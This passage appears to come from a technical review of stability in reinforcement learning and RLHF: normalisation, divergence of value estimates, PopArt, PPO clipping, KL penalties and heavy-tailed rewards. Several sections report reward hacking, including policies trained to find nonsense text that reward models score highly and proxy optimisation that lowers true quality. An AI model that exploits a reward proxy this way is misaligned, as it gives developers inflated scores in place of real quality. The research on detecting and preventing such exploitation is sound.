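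### Overconfident predictions

Division can do more harm when the outcome is partly random. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to predict the probability of a yes-or-no outcome and rewarded them with the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome. This reward is highest on average when the prediction equals the true probability.

Suppose the true probability of "yes" is 0.8 and the policy compares predictions of 0.8 and 0.9. The prediction of 0.9 earns 0.12 more than 0.8 when the outcome is "yes" and 0.69 less when it is "no". Its average reward relative to 0.8 is 0.8 × 0.12 − 0.2 × 0.69 = −0.04, so training should favour 0.8. With division, the better prediction in each pair gets 1 and the worse gets −1, so a large loss counts no more than a small gain. The prediction of 0.9 is better 80% of the time, so its average advantage is 0.6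 and training favours it instead.

In the first experiment, the questions fell into 20 categories with known probabilities. GRPO drove the predictions to the lowest or highest value available. The average gap between predicted and actual frequencies was 0.239 with GRPO and 0.002 without division. The second experiment used data from real experiments, and Qwen3-4B predicted whether disabling a gene would strongly affect a cell. The average gap was 0.292 with GRPO and 0.036 without division. Accuracy was almost the same with and without division, at 67% and 68%, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

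Bereket and Leskovec also identify a feedback loop. As predictions become more extreme, the division further reduces the penalty for overconfidence, which encourages still more extreme predictions. Removing the division helped, but a better reward model would not have, because the reward in these experiments already measured the intended goal correctly.

### Bounded steps and unbounded movement

Normalisation can limit how far one update moves the policy. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) notes that standardised right-or-wrong advantages have a mean square of one, so their average size cannot exceed one. If the gradient of each answer's log-probability has length at most S, a plain gradient step on one prompt moves the weights by at most αS, where α is the step size. This limit holds only if the answers are sampled from the current policy and the gradients stay bounded. In a real network,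 gradients can grow, and optimisers such as Adam rescale them.

Division can also weaken a separate KL penalty. In the example with sigmoid rewards of 0.982 and 0.993, dividing by the standard deviation multiplies the reward by about 177, which has the same effect for that prompt as making β 177 times smaller. If the penalty is included in the reward before normalisation, division rescales both together, and the same applies to an exploration bonus.

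Normalising advantages limits each step but not the total distance the policy moves, as with the clipped weight updates in the robot experiments. Normalised advantages compare answers only with one another, so they contain no information about how far the policy has moved from the reference model. Fu and colleagues' run with rewards normalised by mean and standard deviation ended with a win rate of 0.03%. DAPO normalises advantages within groups but deliberately omits a KL penalty, so the policy can end up far from its starting point.

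## Keeping value estimates finite

A policy trained with a critic can fail even when its rewards are bounded, because the critic's predictions can grow without limit. Waiting for the full discounted sum of rewards is slow, so engineers often train each prediction towards the reward just received plus the discounted prediction for the next situation, r + γV(new). This is called *bootstrapping*. The gap between target and prediction is the one-step advantage from earlier, r + γV(new) − V(old), also known as the temporal-difference (TD) error. The network being trained also produces V(new), so an update can move the target as well as the prediction.

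### Divergence with zero reward

Suppose a critic has a single weight w and predicts a value of w for state A and 2w for state B. State A leads to state B and every reward is zero, so the correct weight is zero. If training updates only the prediction for A, each update adds α(2γw − w) to the weight:

w ← w(1 + α(2γ − 1))

Each update raises the prediction for A towards its target but raises the prediction for B twice as much. As with Hebbian growth, the size of each update is proportional to the weight. With a step size α of 0.1 and a discount γ of 0.99, each update multiplies the weight by 1.098, so after 100 updates it is about 11,500 times its starting value.

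Bounding the reward cannot stop this loop, because the reward is already zero. Clipping the target would keep the value estimates finite. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and γ is 0.99, no true value can exceed 100 in magnitude, so an engineer could clip targets at ±100. A weight that starts above zero would then settle at 100, although the correct weight is 0.

Researchers call the combination behind such failures the deadly triad: bootstrapping, predictions that share weights, and off-policy learning, which means training on data that the current policy did not produce. In the example, the policy always moves on to state B, but training never updates B. If B ends the task, an update there pulls its value estimate, 2w, towards zero and multiplies w by 0.6. Applying a fifth of the updates to B, chosen at random, would be enough to shrink the expected weight. In RLHF, PPO trains its critic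 on whole completions from a recent policy, so the critic receives such corrections.

A discount below 0.5 would also stop the growth, but a reward ten steps away would then count for less than 0.1% of its value.

### Self-excitation in offline learning

In offline learning, an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded actions and cannot try new ones. Its critic estimates Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s, and the training target uses the next action with the highest estimate. If that action never appears in the data, no update corrects its estimate directly.

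Earlier work blamed divergence on these unfamiliar actions. Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*, explain how the errors feed on themselves, a process they call self-excitation. They start from a measure of how strongly two predictions are linked:

k(x, x′) = ∇θQ(x) · ∇θQ(x′)

Here x and x′ are state–action pairs, and ∇θQ(x) is the direction in which the weights must move to raise the prediction for x. If k is large, an update that raises one prediction also raises the other. For a single recorded step from x to x*, each update multiplies the TD error by

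1 + α(γk(x*, x) − k(x, x))

In the two-state example, k(A, A) is 1 and k(B, A) is 2, which gives the factor 1 + α(2γ − 1) found above. The error grows when the discounted target rises faster than the prediction.

For a whole dataset, γk(x*, x) − k(x, x) becomes a matrix with one row and one column per recorded step. Its largest eigenvalue is the self-excite eigenvalue measure (SEEM). Errors grow if SEEM is positive and shrink if it is negative. The proof assumes that updates are very small, that the policy's preferred actions have stopped changing, and that the relative strengths of the links between predictions stay constant. Yue and colleagues observed the last two conditions in all their test environments but do not know why they arise.

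SEEM was tested on D4RL, a benchmark of recorded behaviour from simulated robots. Across runs with different discounts, the runs with a positive SEEM were the ones whose predictions eventually passed one million. Within a run, estimates stayed stable until SEEM rose to a large positive value.

The theory can predict when a run will crash. For a two-layer network trained by plain gradient descent, one divided by the size of the error should fall linearly. Yue and colleagues fitted a line to this value over steps 450 to 500 of one run, and the line reached zero at step 605. When they continued training, the predictions and weights became invalid numbers at that step. The error grows faster than exponentially because the links between predictions strengthen as the weights grow.

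Adam, a common optimiser, rescales each weight's update, which slows the growth without stopping it. The length of the weight vector then grows in proportion to the number of steps, and the predictions grow as the number of steps raised to the power of the number of layers. In a three-layer network, the predictions grew with the cube of the number of steps, which matches the theory.

### Why layer normalisation breaks the loop

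An ordinary network of this kind becomes almost linear far from its training data, so a small change in its predictions near the data can cause a large change far away. In a two-layer network with two inputs, raising the prediction at (0.1, 0.2) raised the prediction at (4, 4) about 4.5 times as much. Such networks also tend to give extreme actions the highest values, so the targets come from the region where the feedback is strongest.

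Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a layer's signals for one input and divides the result by their standard deviation. If an input grows tenfold, the normalised signals hardly change, so the prediction cannot keep rising in proportion to the input. When Yue and colleagues added this step to the two-input network, the effect of an update was largest at the updated point and faded with distance. This reduces the link k(x*, x) and lowers SEEM.

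On a walking-robot task, layer normalisation kept SEEM low and the value estimates stable. Weight normalisation, which separates the length of each weight vector from its direction, also reduced the divergence, but by less. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step, and dropout, which switches off random units, hardly changed the divergence. With batch normalisation, which uses statistics from a whole batch of inputs, SEEM started low but rose during training, and the value estimates fluctuated widely.

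Yue and colleagues then added layer normalisation to Diffusion-QL, an offline method, and tested it on six tasks in which a four-legged robot must navigate a maze.

| Method | Average of last ten checkpoints | Best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-QL | 29.6 | 75.4 |
| With layer normalisation | 80.8 | 87.4 |

Most of the gain from layer normalisation came from avoiding a late decline, much as the centred sigmoid helped more at the end of Fu and colleagues' runs than at the best checkpoint. On one large maze, Diffusion-QL with a weak pull towards the recorded actions reached a decent score before its values diverged and the score dropped to zero. A strong pull stopped the divergence, but the robot then copied poor recordings and never got out of the maze. With layer normalisation, the weak pull was enough.

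Layer normalisation made little difference when Yue and colleagues used nine full locomotion datasets, but a large one when they kept only 1% of the recorded steps. With so little data, every method they tested diverged, including those designed to give cautious estimates. Adding layer normalisation raised the total score of one such method, CQL, from about 50 to 300, and that of another, TD3+BC, from 70 to 228.

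### Online learning and target networks

An online agent can try an overvalued action and find out that the reward is poor, but online methods still often use a *target network*, a slowly updated copy of the critic that supplies the predicted value of the next state. The copy delays the feedback but does not always remove it. In the two-state example, if the weight fully adjusts to the targets from each frozen copy before the next is made, it still grows by a factor of 1.98 per copy.

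Yue and colleagues tested whether layer normalisation could replace the target network in soft actor-critic, a standard online method, on the Hopper and Walker robot tasks. The agent scored near zero with neither safeguard, but with layer normalisation alone it did as well as the usual version with a target network. Two tasks are little evidence for a general rule, and the SEEM theory does not cover online learning, where new data keep changing the links between predictions.

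### Rewards of very different sizes

Values can also be finite but too large for a network to learn easily. A steady reward of 1 per step is worth 100 at γ = 0.99 and 1,000 at γ = 0.999. *Reward centring* subtracts the average reward from every reward, which would reduce both values to zero. In a task that never ends, subtracting a constant c lowers every value by c/(1 − γ), so the ranking of actions stays the same. In a task that can end, it may change the best policy, because c is subtracted more times in longer episodes. Centring does not narrow the gap between large and small rewards.

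DQN, the deep Q-network that learned to play Atari games, clipped rewards and TD errors to [−1, 1]. This let one step size work across many games, but it also removed the difference between large and small rewards. In Ms. Pac-Man, eating a ghost can earn up to 1,600 points and a pellet far fewer, yet DQN received a reward of 1 for either. With clipped rewards, the agent learns to collect rewards often rather than to reach a high total score.

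In *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) proposed replacing reward clipping with PopArt, which keeps the true rewards and normalises the critic's targets in two steps.

The first step updates running estimates of the targets' mean μ and standard deviation σ, then replaces each target Y with (Y − μ)/σ. If β is the weight given to the newest target, the normalised target cannot exceed

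√((1 − β)/β)

in absolute value. The limit is about 100 for β = 0.0001, whatever the size of the rewards. For β = 1/8 it is 2.65, the same as the largest GRPO advantage in a group of eight.

Changing μ and σ would by itself change every prediction, because the critic converts its normalised output n back into a value by computing σn + μ. For example, with σ = 1 and μ = 0, an output of 2 means a value of 2. If σ rises to 10 and μ to 5, the same output means 25. The second step therefore adjusts the weights w and bias b of the last layer:

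w_new = (σ/σ_new)w

b_new = (σb + μ − μ_new)/σ_new

In the example, the output becomes −0.3, and 10 × (−0.3) + 5 is again 2.

Van Hasselt and colleagues tested whether both steps were needed by training a network to read binary numbers up to 1,023, with a target of 65,535 appearing once every 1,000 samples. Without normalisation, the large target required a small step size, so the network learned slowly. Normalisation alone allowed faster learning, but each large target disrupted the predictions for the small ones. PopArt learned quickly without disrupting those predictions.

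### What PopArt achieved

Van Hasselt and colleagues trained a separate agent on each of 57 Atari games. With raw rewards, the typical size of the gradient varied by more than six orders of magnitude across 95% of the games. Clipping the rewards reduced this range to almost four orders of magnitude, and PopArt reduced it to less than two. The PopArt agents did at least as well as the clipped ones on 32 of the 57 games. The median difference in score, measured relative to human play, was 0.4 percentage points, and the mean was 34.

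The large mean reflects big gains on some games. In Ms. Pac-Man, the PopArt agent learned to hunt ghosts. In Time Pilot, it learned to shoot a mothership quickly for a large bonus, but the agent trained on clipped rewards shot at everything that moved and scored more in the long run. Both agents used a discount of 0.99 and looked only about a dozen seconds ahead, so the true rewards encouraged a shortsighted strategy.

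The benefit was much clearer when one agent had to learn all 57 games. In *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018) added PopArt to IMPALA, an agent with a critic. They kept a separate mean and standard deviation for each game, which they also used to rescale the policy's updates. The table gives median scores across the games, where 0% is random play and 100% is human performance.

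| Rewards | IMPALA | IMPALA with PopArt |
|---|---|---|
| Clipped | 59.7% | 110.7% |
| Unclipped | 0.3% | 107.0% |

PopArt helped even with clipped rewards because games also differ in how often they give points, and total returns differ as a result.

PopArt does not prevent self-excitation. Van Hasselt and colleagues prove that, under plain gradient descent, it is equivalent to dividing the lower layers' updates by σ² and leaving the last layer's updates unchanged. The two-state critic has only a last layer, so PopArt does not scale down its updates. Even with the bias that PopArt requires, the critic's error grows by a factor of 1.097 per update, almost as fast as before. An engineer may therefore need layer normalisation for stability as well as PopArt for scale.

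Very small rewards may also remain a problem. In *Self-Discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, Luo (2026) multiplied the rewards in Catch, a simple game of catching a falling ball, by three constants and trained the actor-critic method A2C with and without PopArt, using 12 runs per setting. A score of 0 means random play and 1 means perfect play.

| Reward scale | A2C | A2C with PopArt |
|---|---|---|
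| 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0.993 | 0.975 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.996 |

PopArt restored learning at the large scale but not at the small one. One possible reason is that implementations often put a lower limit on σ to avoid dividing by almost zero. If that limit exceeds the true spread of the targets, small targets stay small after normalisation. The task was still learnable at a scale of 0.001, where Disco103, a machine-discovered learning rule and the main subject of Luo's work, scored 0.83. When the source of the rewards is known, a simple precaution is to multiply them by a suitable constant before training.

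### An error that prediction cannot cancel

Values can also grow without limit if the TD error never reaches zero. Normally, a critic that has learned to expect a reward stops changing when the reward arrives. Many neuroscientists think that bursts of dopamine carry a similar error signal in the brain. Redish (2004), in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, proposed that addictive drugs trigger dopamine directly, so the signal persists however well the brain predicts the drug. For a delay of one step, the model's error is

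δ = max(γ(R + V(new)) − V(old) + D, D)

Here R is the ordinary reward from the drug and D is the extra dopamine. Since δ is never below D, each dose raises V(old) by at least αD. Redish's simulations used R = 1 and D = 0.025. At a learning rate of 0.1, for example, 400 doses would raise V(old) by at least 1, the size of the ordinary reward.

The floor, more than the extra dopamine, makes V(old) grow endlessly, even when D is tiny. The growth is in equal steps, not exponential as in the two-state example. Without the floor, D would act as a slightly larger reward, and V(old) would settle at γ(R + V(new)) + D.

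Redish thought it highly unlikely that values in a real brain grow forever, because the body adapts to drugs. In a variant of the model, each dose weakens the effect of all later rewards and dopamine surges by 1%, so the guaranteed increases add up to at most 100 times the first one. Values stayed finite, and the simulated behaviour was otherwise similar to the original model's.

### The blocking prediction in animals

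The model makes the testable prediction that *blocking* should disappear when the reward is a drug that always produces a positive error. In blocking, an animal first learns that a tone predicts food. When a light later appears with the tone, the animal learns little about the light, because the tone already predicts the food and no error remains. If the drug always produces a positive error, the animal should learn about the light as well.

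The first test contradicted the model. In 2007, Panlilio and colleagues found that rats did show blocking with cocaine, as Redish recounts in *Addiction from a Computational Perspective* (2021).

In *The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders as a Possible Factor* (2014), Jaffe, Pham and colleagues suspected that the choice of drug mattered. Cocaine slows the removal of dopamine, whereas nicotine strengthens the short bursts thought to carry the error signal. They gave rats food or nicotine together with an original cue for ten days, then introduced a new cue for four days. Other rats received the original cue at times unrelated to the food or nicotine, so it could not block the new one. In the final test, pressing one of two levers switched on the new cue. The table shows that lever's share of all presses, where 0.50 means no preference.

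| Reward | Original cue predicted the reward | Original cue was unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Nicotine | 0.57 | 0.55 |

The rats showed blocking with food but not with nicotine. However, neither nicotine group reliably preferred the new cue's lever, so the rats may have learned too little about that cue for blocking to show. The difference between food and nicotine was also not statistically significant (p = 0.08). The seven rats that had responded most to the original nicotine cue did favour the new one, with a share of 0.74, compared with 0.50 for the least responsive rats. Redish counts this result as confirmation of the model, but it is weak evidence because it comes from only seven rats.

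Other experiments challenge the idea that every dose adds value. Redish describes a 2010 study in which Marks and colleagues trained rats to press two levers for equal doses of cocaine, then removed one lever and reduced the dose from the other. The model implies that the remaining lever should keep gaining value, but the results did not fit that prediction. *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward* reports that rats preferred saccharin to cocaine, even though cocaine raises dopamine much more.

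Redish replies that runaway valuation may occur only in the minority of animals that become addicted, just as most people who try a drug do not. A related prediction of the model is better supported, that experienced animals should show one dopamine surge at the cue and another at the drug. Experiments have detected both, although in different parts of the nucleus accumbens, a brain region involved in reward. These surges are consistent with an error that prediction cannot cancel, but they do not show that value grows without limit. In a bounded version, which *Generalized cue reactivity in rat dopamine neurons after opioids* describes as a leading hypothesis, the dopamine response to drug cues keeps strengthening until it approaches a maximum.

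## Limiting how far the policy moves from its starting point

Even when rewards, advantages and value estimates are all bounded, a policy can move far from its starting point through many small updates. PPO's clipping limits each update by comparing the policy with the version that generated the latest batch of outputs. The KL penalty in the standard RLHF objective limits the total distance moved over the whole run by comparing the policy with the reference model.

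### PPO's clip, case by case

Sampling text is slow, so engineers like to take several gradient steps on each batch. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) warns that doing this with the plain policy gradient often changes the policy destructively, and introduces PPO to prevent that. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that PPO and GRPO, which uses PPO's clipping, now dominate language-model training.

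For each token in the batch, PPO computes the ratio

ρ = π(token) / π_old(token)

where π_old is the policy that wrote the batch, so ρ starts at 1. It then maximises

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where A is the advantage and ε is a small number such as 0.2. With ε = 0.2, there are six cases.

| Advantage | ρ below 0.8 | ρ from 0.8 to 1.2 | ρ above 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Raises the probability | Raises the probability | No update |
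| Negative | No update | Lowers the probability | Lowers the probability, with no limit on strength |

If A = 1, the objective equals the ratio ρ up to 1.2 and stays at 1.2 beyond that, so making the token still more likely doesn't increase the objective. If ρ has fallen to 0.5, the minimum is the unclipped value, so the update still raises the token's probability.

If A = −1, the objective stays at −0.8 for every ratio below 0.8, so making the token still less likely doesn't improve it. But if the ratio has risen to 5, which can happen because updates for other tokens change the same weights, the objective is −5, and the update pushes the probability down five times as hard as it would at a ratio of 1. Lowering the probability is correct, but the size of the push has no upper limit, so a few such tokens can dominate a batch. *BandPO* (2026) describes a remedy by Ye and colleagues, an extra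 lower bound on the objective, which a language-model training framework has since adopted. If the bound is three times the advantage, for example, the objective becomes flat once the ratio passes 3.

### Why clipped steps add up

Schulman and colleagues describe the clip as removing the incentive to move the ratio outside the allowed range, but the clip does not keep the ratio within that range. Once clipping stops a token's own update, nothing pulls its ratio back, and updates for other tokens can move it further out. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) therefore recommends adding a KL term if the policy has to stay within a fixed distance.

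The ratio of one sampled token is also a poor measure of how much the policy has changed. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that it amounts to a single-sample estimate of the total variation distance, which is half the sum of all absolute changes in probability. If a common token's probability falls from 0.90 to 0.75, the clip allows the change because the ratio is 0.83, even though 15% of the total probability has moved. A rare token whose probability rises from 0.001 to 0.002 has moved only 0.1% of the total, but its ratio is 2, so the clip blocks any further rise.

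After each batch, the current policy becomes the new π_old and every ratio returns to 1. If a token's probability rises by the full 20% each time, it can go from 0.001 to near certainty in 38 batches. Schulman and colleagues measured a KL divergence of about 0.02 nats after the first update on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. For a policy that draws its actions from a normal distribution with a fixed spread, KL divergence grows with the square of the distance its mean has moved. A hundred such updates in the same direction would produce 200 nats, while a hundred in random directions would produce about 2.

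Schulman and colleagues compared the clip with other limits on policy change, using seven simulated robot tasks with three runs per task. A score of 0 means random behaviour and 1 means the best result from any method.

| Limit on each update | Best average score |
|---|---|
| None | −0.39 |
| Clip | 0.82 |
| KL penalty with adjusted β | 0.74 |
| KL penalty with fixed β | 0.72 |

In this experiment the penalty, like the clip, compared each policy with the previous one. The result supports limiting each update, but the experiment did not test a limit on total distance from the starting policy.

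### Penalty, cap or early stopping

Developers can limit the total distance with a KL penalty, a KL cap or early stopping. A cap sets a maximum divergence in nats, which developers often enforce approximately by adjusting the penalty coefficient β during the run. Schulman and colleagues use a version of this rule for single updates, doubling β when the measured divergence exceeds 1.5 times the target and halving it when the divergence falls below the target divided by 1.5. Early stopping does not change the objective and keeps the checkpoint that does best on a separate score.

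For a fixed reward, every cap has the same best policy as a penalty with some value of β. The cap and the penalty differ when the scale of the reward changes. In the two-answer example, if the long answer's reward rises from 1 to 10, a penalty with β = 1 lets that answer's probability rise from 0.73 to almost 1, but a cap of 0.11 nats keeps it at 0.73.

Early stopping is the simplest choice for a developer with a trustworthy second score and frequent checkpoints. Gao and colleagues found that adding a penalty did not increase the gold reward at a given divergence. A penalty is more useful in a long run with infrequent checks, because the policy settles instead of continuing to drift, but it needs a stable reward scale. A cap is better when the scale may drift or the developer plans to replace the reward model, but it needs a budget measured with a similar reward model and the same training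 method. Any of these can be used alongside PPO's clip.

### When almost no KL buys unlimited reward

A penalty or cap on divergence helps only if a small divergence also means a small change in the outputs' average reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that an arbitrarily small divergence can sometimes produce an arbitrarily large change in average reward.

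The result depends on how often extreme rewards occur. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential, so that e^(sx) · P(X > x) grows without limit as x increases, for every positive s. Financial returns are an example. Normal and exponential distributions are *light-tailed*.

Suppose the rewards of the reference model's outputs are heavy-tailed with a finite mean. Then for any average reward and any KL limit above zero, some policy exceeds that average while staying within the limit. The proof uses a policy that moves a small probability p onto outputs with rewards above a high threshold t. If the reference model produces such outputs with probability q, the KL divergence is roughly p · log(p/q). To raise the average by about M, p only has to be about M/t, so the divergence is at most about (M/t) · log(1/q). In a heavy tail, log(1/q)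 grows more slowly than t, so the divergence tends to zero as the threshold rises.

Suppose outcomes under the starting policy have a tail P(X > t) = 1/t² for t above 1. Outcomes above 10,000 then have a chance of one in 100 million and average 20,000. A policy that produces them with probability 0.001 raises the mean by about 20. Its KL divergence from the starting policy is 0.001 × log(0.001/10⁻⁸), or 0.0115 nats, minus about 0.001 because all other outcomes become slightly less likely, for a total of about 0.01 nats.

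| Threshold | Probability above it | Added to the mean | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 10⁻³ | 20 | 0.01 |
| 10⁶ | 10⁻⁵ | 20 | 0.00015 |
| 10⁸ | 10⁻⁷ | 20 | 0.000002 |
| 10⁸ | 10⁻⁵ | 2,000 | 0.00024 |

If the tail were exponential, with P(X > t) = e^(−t), raising the mean by 20 would require a KL divergence of at least 17 nats.

Kwa and colleagues extend the proof to language models. A model builds its text one token at a time, and the reward depends only on the finished text, so for any chosen distribution over finished texts, some policy can reproduce it.

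They then write the proxy reward as the true quality plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed and the quality is light-tailed, the average proxy reward can grow without limit while quality stays no higher than the reference model's. They call this catastrophic Goodhart.

When the tails are light, however, a bounded KL divergence allows only a bounded gain in average reward, and the gain shrinks to zero along with the divergence. If error and quality are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, the best policy's expected quality grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens. This is because a very high total score most likely comes from quality and error both being high, whereas in a heavy tail it usually comes from one huge error.

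Kwa and colleagues found the same split without using KL divergence, in a simple filter that accepts only outputs scoring above a threshold. Under slightly stronger assumptions about the tails, raising the threshold returns expected quality to the reference level if the error is heavy-tailed, and increases it without limit if the error is light-tailed.

The theorem shows that such bad policies exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think that with a penalty, reward and divergence would more likely grow together, which might still improve quality. They are more pessimistic about a cap, because a policy can then get more reward by making its rare exploits more extreme, and it can free some of its KL budget for this by giving up real quality. This argument is informal and is about a toy model.

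### What the tails of real reward models look like

Kwa and colleagues used two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a 1.4-billion-parameter model from OpenAssistant, to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens each. They also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The OpenAssistant model's scores on random tokens looked roughly normally distributed, as did Starling's scores on the Llama texts. One outlier made it unclear whether Starling's scores on random tokens followed the same pattern.

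Sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so they also searched directly for token sequences with high Starling scores. A policy that produced the best sequence 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 in average reward but would diverge from Llama by 13.35 nats, because Llama would almost never write that sequence. This is the reverse of the heavy-tailed example. A heavier tail could still exist, however, because there are more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences and a search cannot cover them all.

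Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, likewise describe common open reward models as roughly light-tailed on familiar prompts. They saw larger extremes when they trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO to find token sequences that an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model scored highly, even if the text was nonsense. Under a KL penalty, the rewards developed a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution, and a separate reward model's score rose and then fell.

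This does not show a heavy tail in Kwa and colleagues' sense, since an exponential tail is also heavier than a normal one. The rewards also came from the attacking policy, whereas the theorem concerns outputs of the reference model. But the result shows that ordinary sampling can miss extreme rewards that training finds.

### Why light tails are not enough

Gao and colleagues saw the gold reward fall, although the theory seems to predict steady improvement when the proxy's errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues suggest that error and quality are probably not independent. They give an example in which quality follows a standard normal distribution. The proxy adds normally distributed noise to answers with quality between −1 and 1 and scores all other answers exactly. Its errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality, but the highest-scoring answers are almost all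 mediocre ones with large positive noise. Expected quality therefore returns to zero as the score threshold rises.

Bounding the reward prevents unlimited proxy reward, but the bound has to apply to each output. If training instead applies a sigmoid to the *average* reward, a policy in the example with the 1/t² tail can bring that sigmoid almost to its maximum by moving only 0.01 nats from its starting point. Real improvement can then raise it very little. If the sigmoid applies to each output before averaging, an extra probability of 0.001 can add at most 0.001 to the average.

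Bounding each output has a drawback when the true reward is itself heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues mention a stock-trading agent that would learn to ignore the difference between large and enormous losses if its rewards were clipped.

### Measuring distance differently

A policy can exploit a heavy tail while its KL divergence stays small, because KL averages the *logarithm* of the likelihood ratio π/π_ref. Averaging the ratio itself penalises rare, large increases far more heavily. The chi-squared divergence is this average minus 1, and the Rényi divergence of order 2 is the logarithm of the average. In the first row of the table above, the policy makes some outcomes 100,000 times as likely. The average ratio is about 101, so the chi-squared divergence is about 100 and the Rényi divergence is 4.6 nats, compared with 0.01 nats of KL.

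Zhang and colleagues prove that a limit on Rényi divergence of any order above 1 limits the gain in average reward, provided the reward's tail shrinks at least as fast as exp(−(x/K)^θ) for some positive K and θ. This condition includes many heavy tails, such as exp(−√x), but not power laws such as 1/x². With a 1/x² tail, the reward has infinite variance, so even a chi-squared limit would leave the average reward unbounded.

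They also tested the idea by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on stretched rewards, raising the size of each proxy score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and keeping its sign, which preserves the ranking. The score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed with a KL penalty, but typically rose and levelled off with Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10. However, every run used β = 1, and Rényi divergence of these orders is never smaller than KL for the same two policies, so some of the stability may come from a stronger overall penalty.

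Penalising large ratios more heavily can also prevent useful improvement. With a KL penalty, an output's weight grows exponentially with its reward, while with a chi-squared penalty it grows only linearly. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) compared the two weightings for choosing among up to 1,024 sampled answers, mainly to maths and science questions. As the number of candidates grew, exponential weighting first improved accuracy and then reduced it. Linear weighting avoided the decline but stopped improving early.

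Hsu and colleagues' method estimates the shape of the tail for each prompt and chooses a weighting between the two. It reached higher accuracy than linear weighting, without the later decline. The estimates varied widely across 500 prompts, and Hsu and colleagues warn that they are noisy with fewer than 50 samples. The results are not comparable with those of Kwa and colleagues, because Hsu and colleagues use rewards between 0 and 1 and call a tail heavy when many answers score close to 1.

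### Comparing the situations a policy reaches

Most KL penalties compare two policies' actions. In tasks with many steps, a small change in actions can lead to very different situations. A driver who takes one different turn may end up in another town, even if every other action was normal. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) therefore compares *occupancy measures*, which record how often a policy reaches each situation and takes each action there, giving less weight to later steps. The distinction matters less for a single written reply, where the situation is just the text so far.

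Laidlaw and colleagues assume that the proxy and true rewards have a positive correlation c over the situations a base policy encounters and the actions it takes. In their traffic simulation, for example, the proxy is average speed and the true goal is a short total commute. These are correlated under typical human driving, but the correlation can break down under optimisation. They count a result as reward hacking only if the optimised policy does worse on the true reward than the base policy.

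They prove a lower bound on the true improvement. Measuring both gains in standard deviations under the base policy,

true gain ≥ (1/c) · ( proxy gain − √((1 − c²) · χ²) )

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the occupancy measures. To see why, split the standardised proxy into c times the true reward plus √(1 − c²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with it. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving to the new policy can raise the average remainder by at most √χ². Whatever proxy gain is left must come from the true reward.

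Suppose χ² is 1 and the proxy gain is 0.9. A correlation of 0.9 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.52, and a correlation of 0.5 guarantees only 0.07. At a correlation of 0.3, the bound is −0.18, so the true reward may fall.

The guarantee holds only if the variances are finite, and it does not cover a policy that reaches situations the base policy never visits, because χ² is then infinite. Setting the penalty from the formula also means estimating c, which requires some measurements of the true reward.

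Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to estimate the divergence. They tested the approach on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood-glucose regulation and RLHF, and in all four, comparing occupancy measures led to a higher true reward than comparing actions. Chi-squared divergence often did better than KL and was less sensitive to the strength of the penalty. Kwa and colleagues point out that their theorem also applies to KL between occupancy measures, so switching to occupancy measures would not by itself solve the heavy-tail problem.

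### Calculating where to stop

If developers know roughly how wrong the proxy is, they can sometimes calculate a stopping point. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues do this for small tasks with a finite number of states and actions. They treat each reward as a vector and measure the angle between the proxy and the true reward, after removing differences that cannot affect how policies rank. An angle of zero means both rewards rank all policies identically.

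A policy's average return is its occupancy measure multiplied by the reward vector, and the possible occupancy measures form a shape with flat sides. Optimisation moves straight in the direction of the proxy reward until it reaches a side, then turns and moves along that side.

For example, suppose a policy is a point (x, y) that starts at (0, 0), where x can be at most 2 and y at most 3. The proxy is 2x + y and the true reward is 2x − y. Moving along the proxy's gradient to (2, 1) raises the proxy to 5 and the true reward to 3. x is then at its limit, so further optimisation increases only y, until the policy reaches (2, 3). This raises the proxy to 7 but lowers the true reward to 1.

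The stopping rule needs an upper limit on the angle between the two rewards. If the limit is θ, movement within 90° − θ of the proxy's direction cannot lower the true reward. In the example, the angle is 53°, so movement within 37° of the proxy's direction is safe. The first stretch follows the proxy exactly, and the second is 63° away from it, so the rule stops at (2, 1), where the true reward peaks. The rule stops if any reward within θ of the proxy could fall, so it can also stop when the true reward would have kept rising.

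Karwowski and colleagues ran 30,400 trials with varied environments, rewards and discounts, and the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of them. They generated the rewards at random, so this figure doesn't estimate the risk in a real project. The calculation is also impractical for a language model, which can produce far too many different texts, and nobody knows the angle between its reward model and human preferences.

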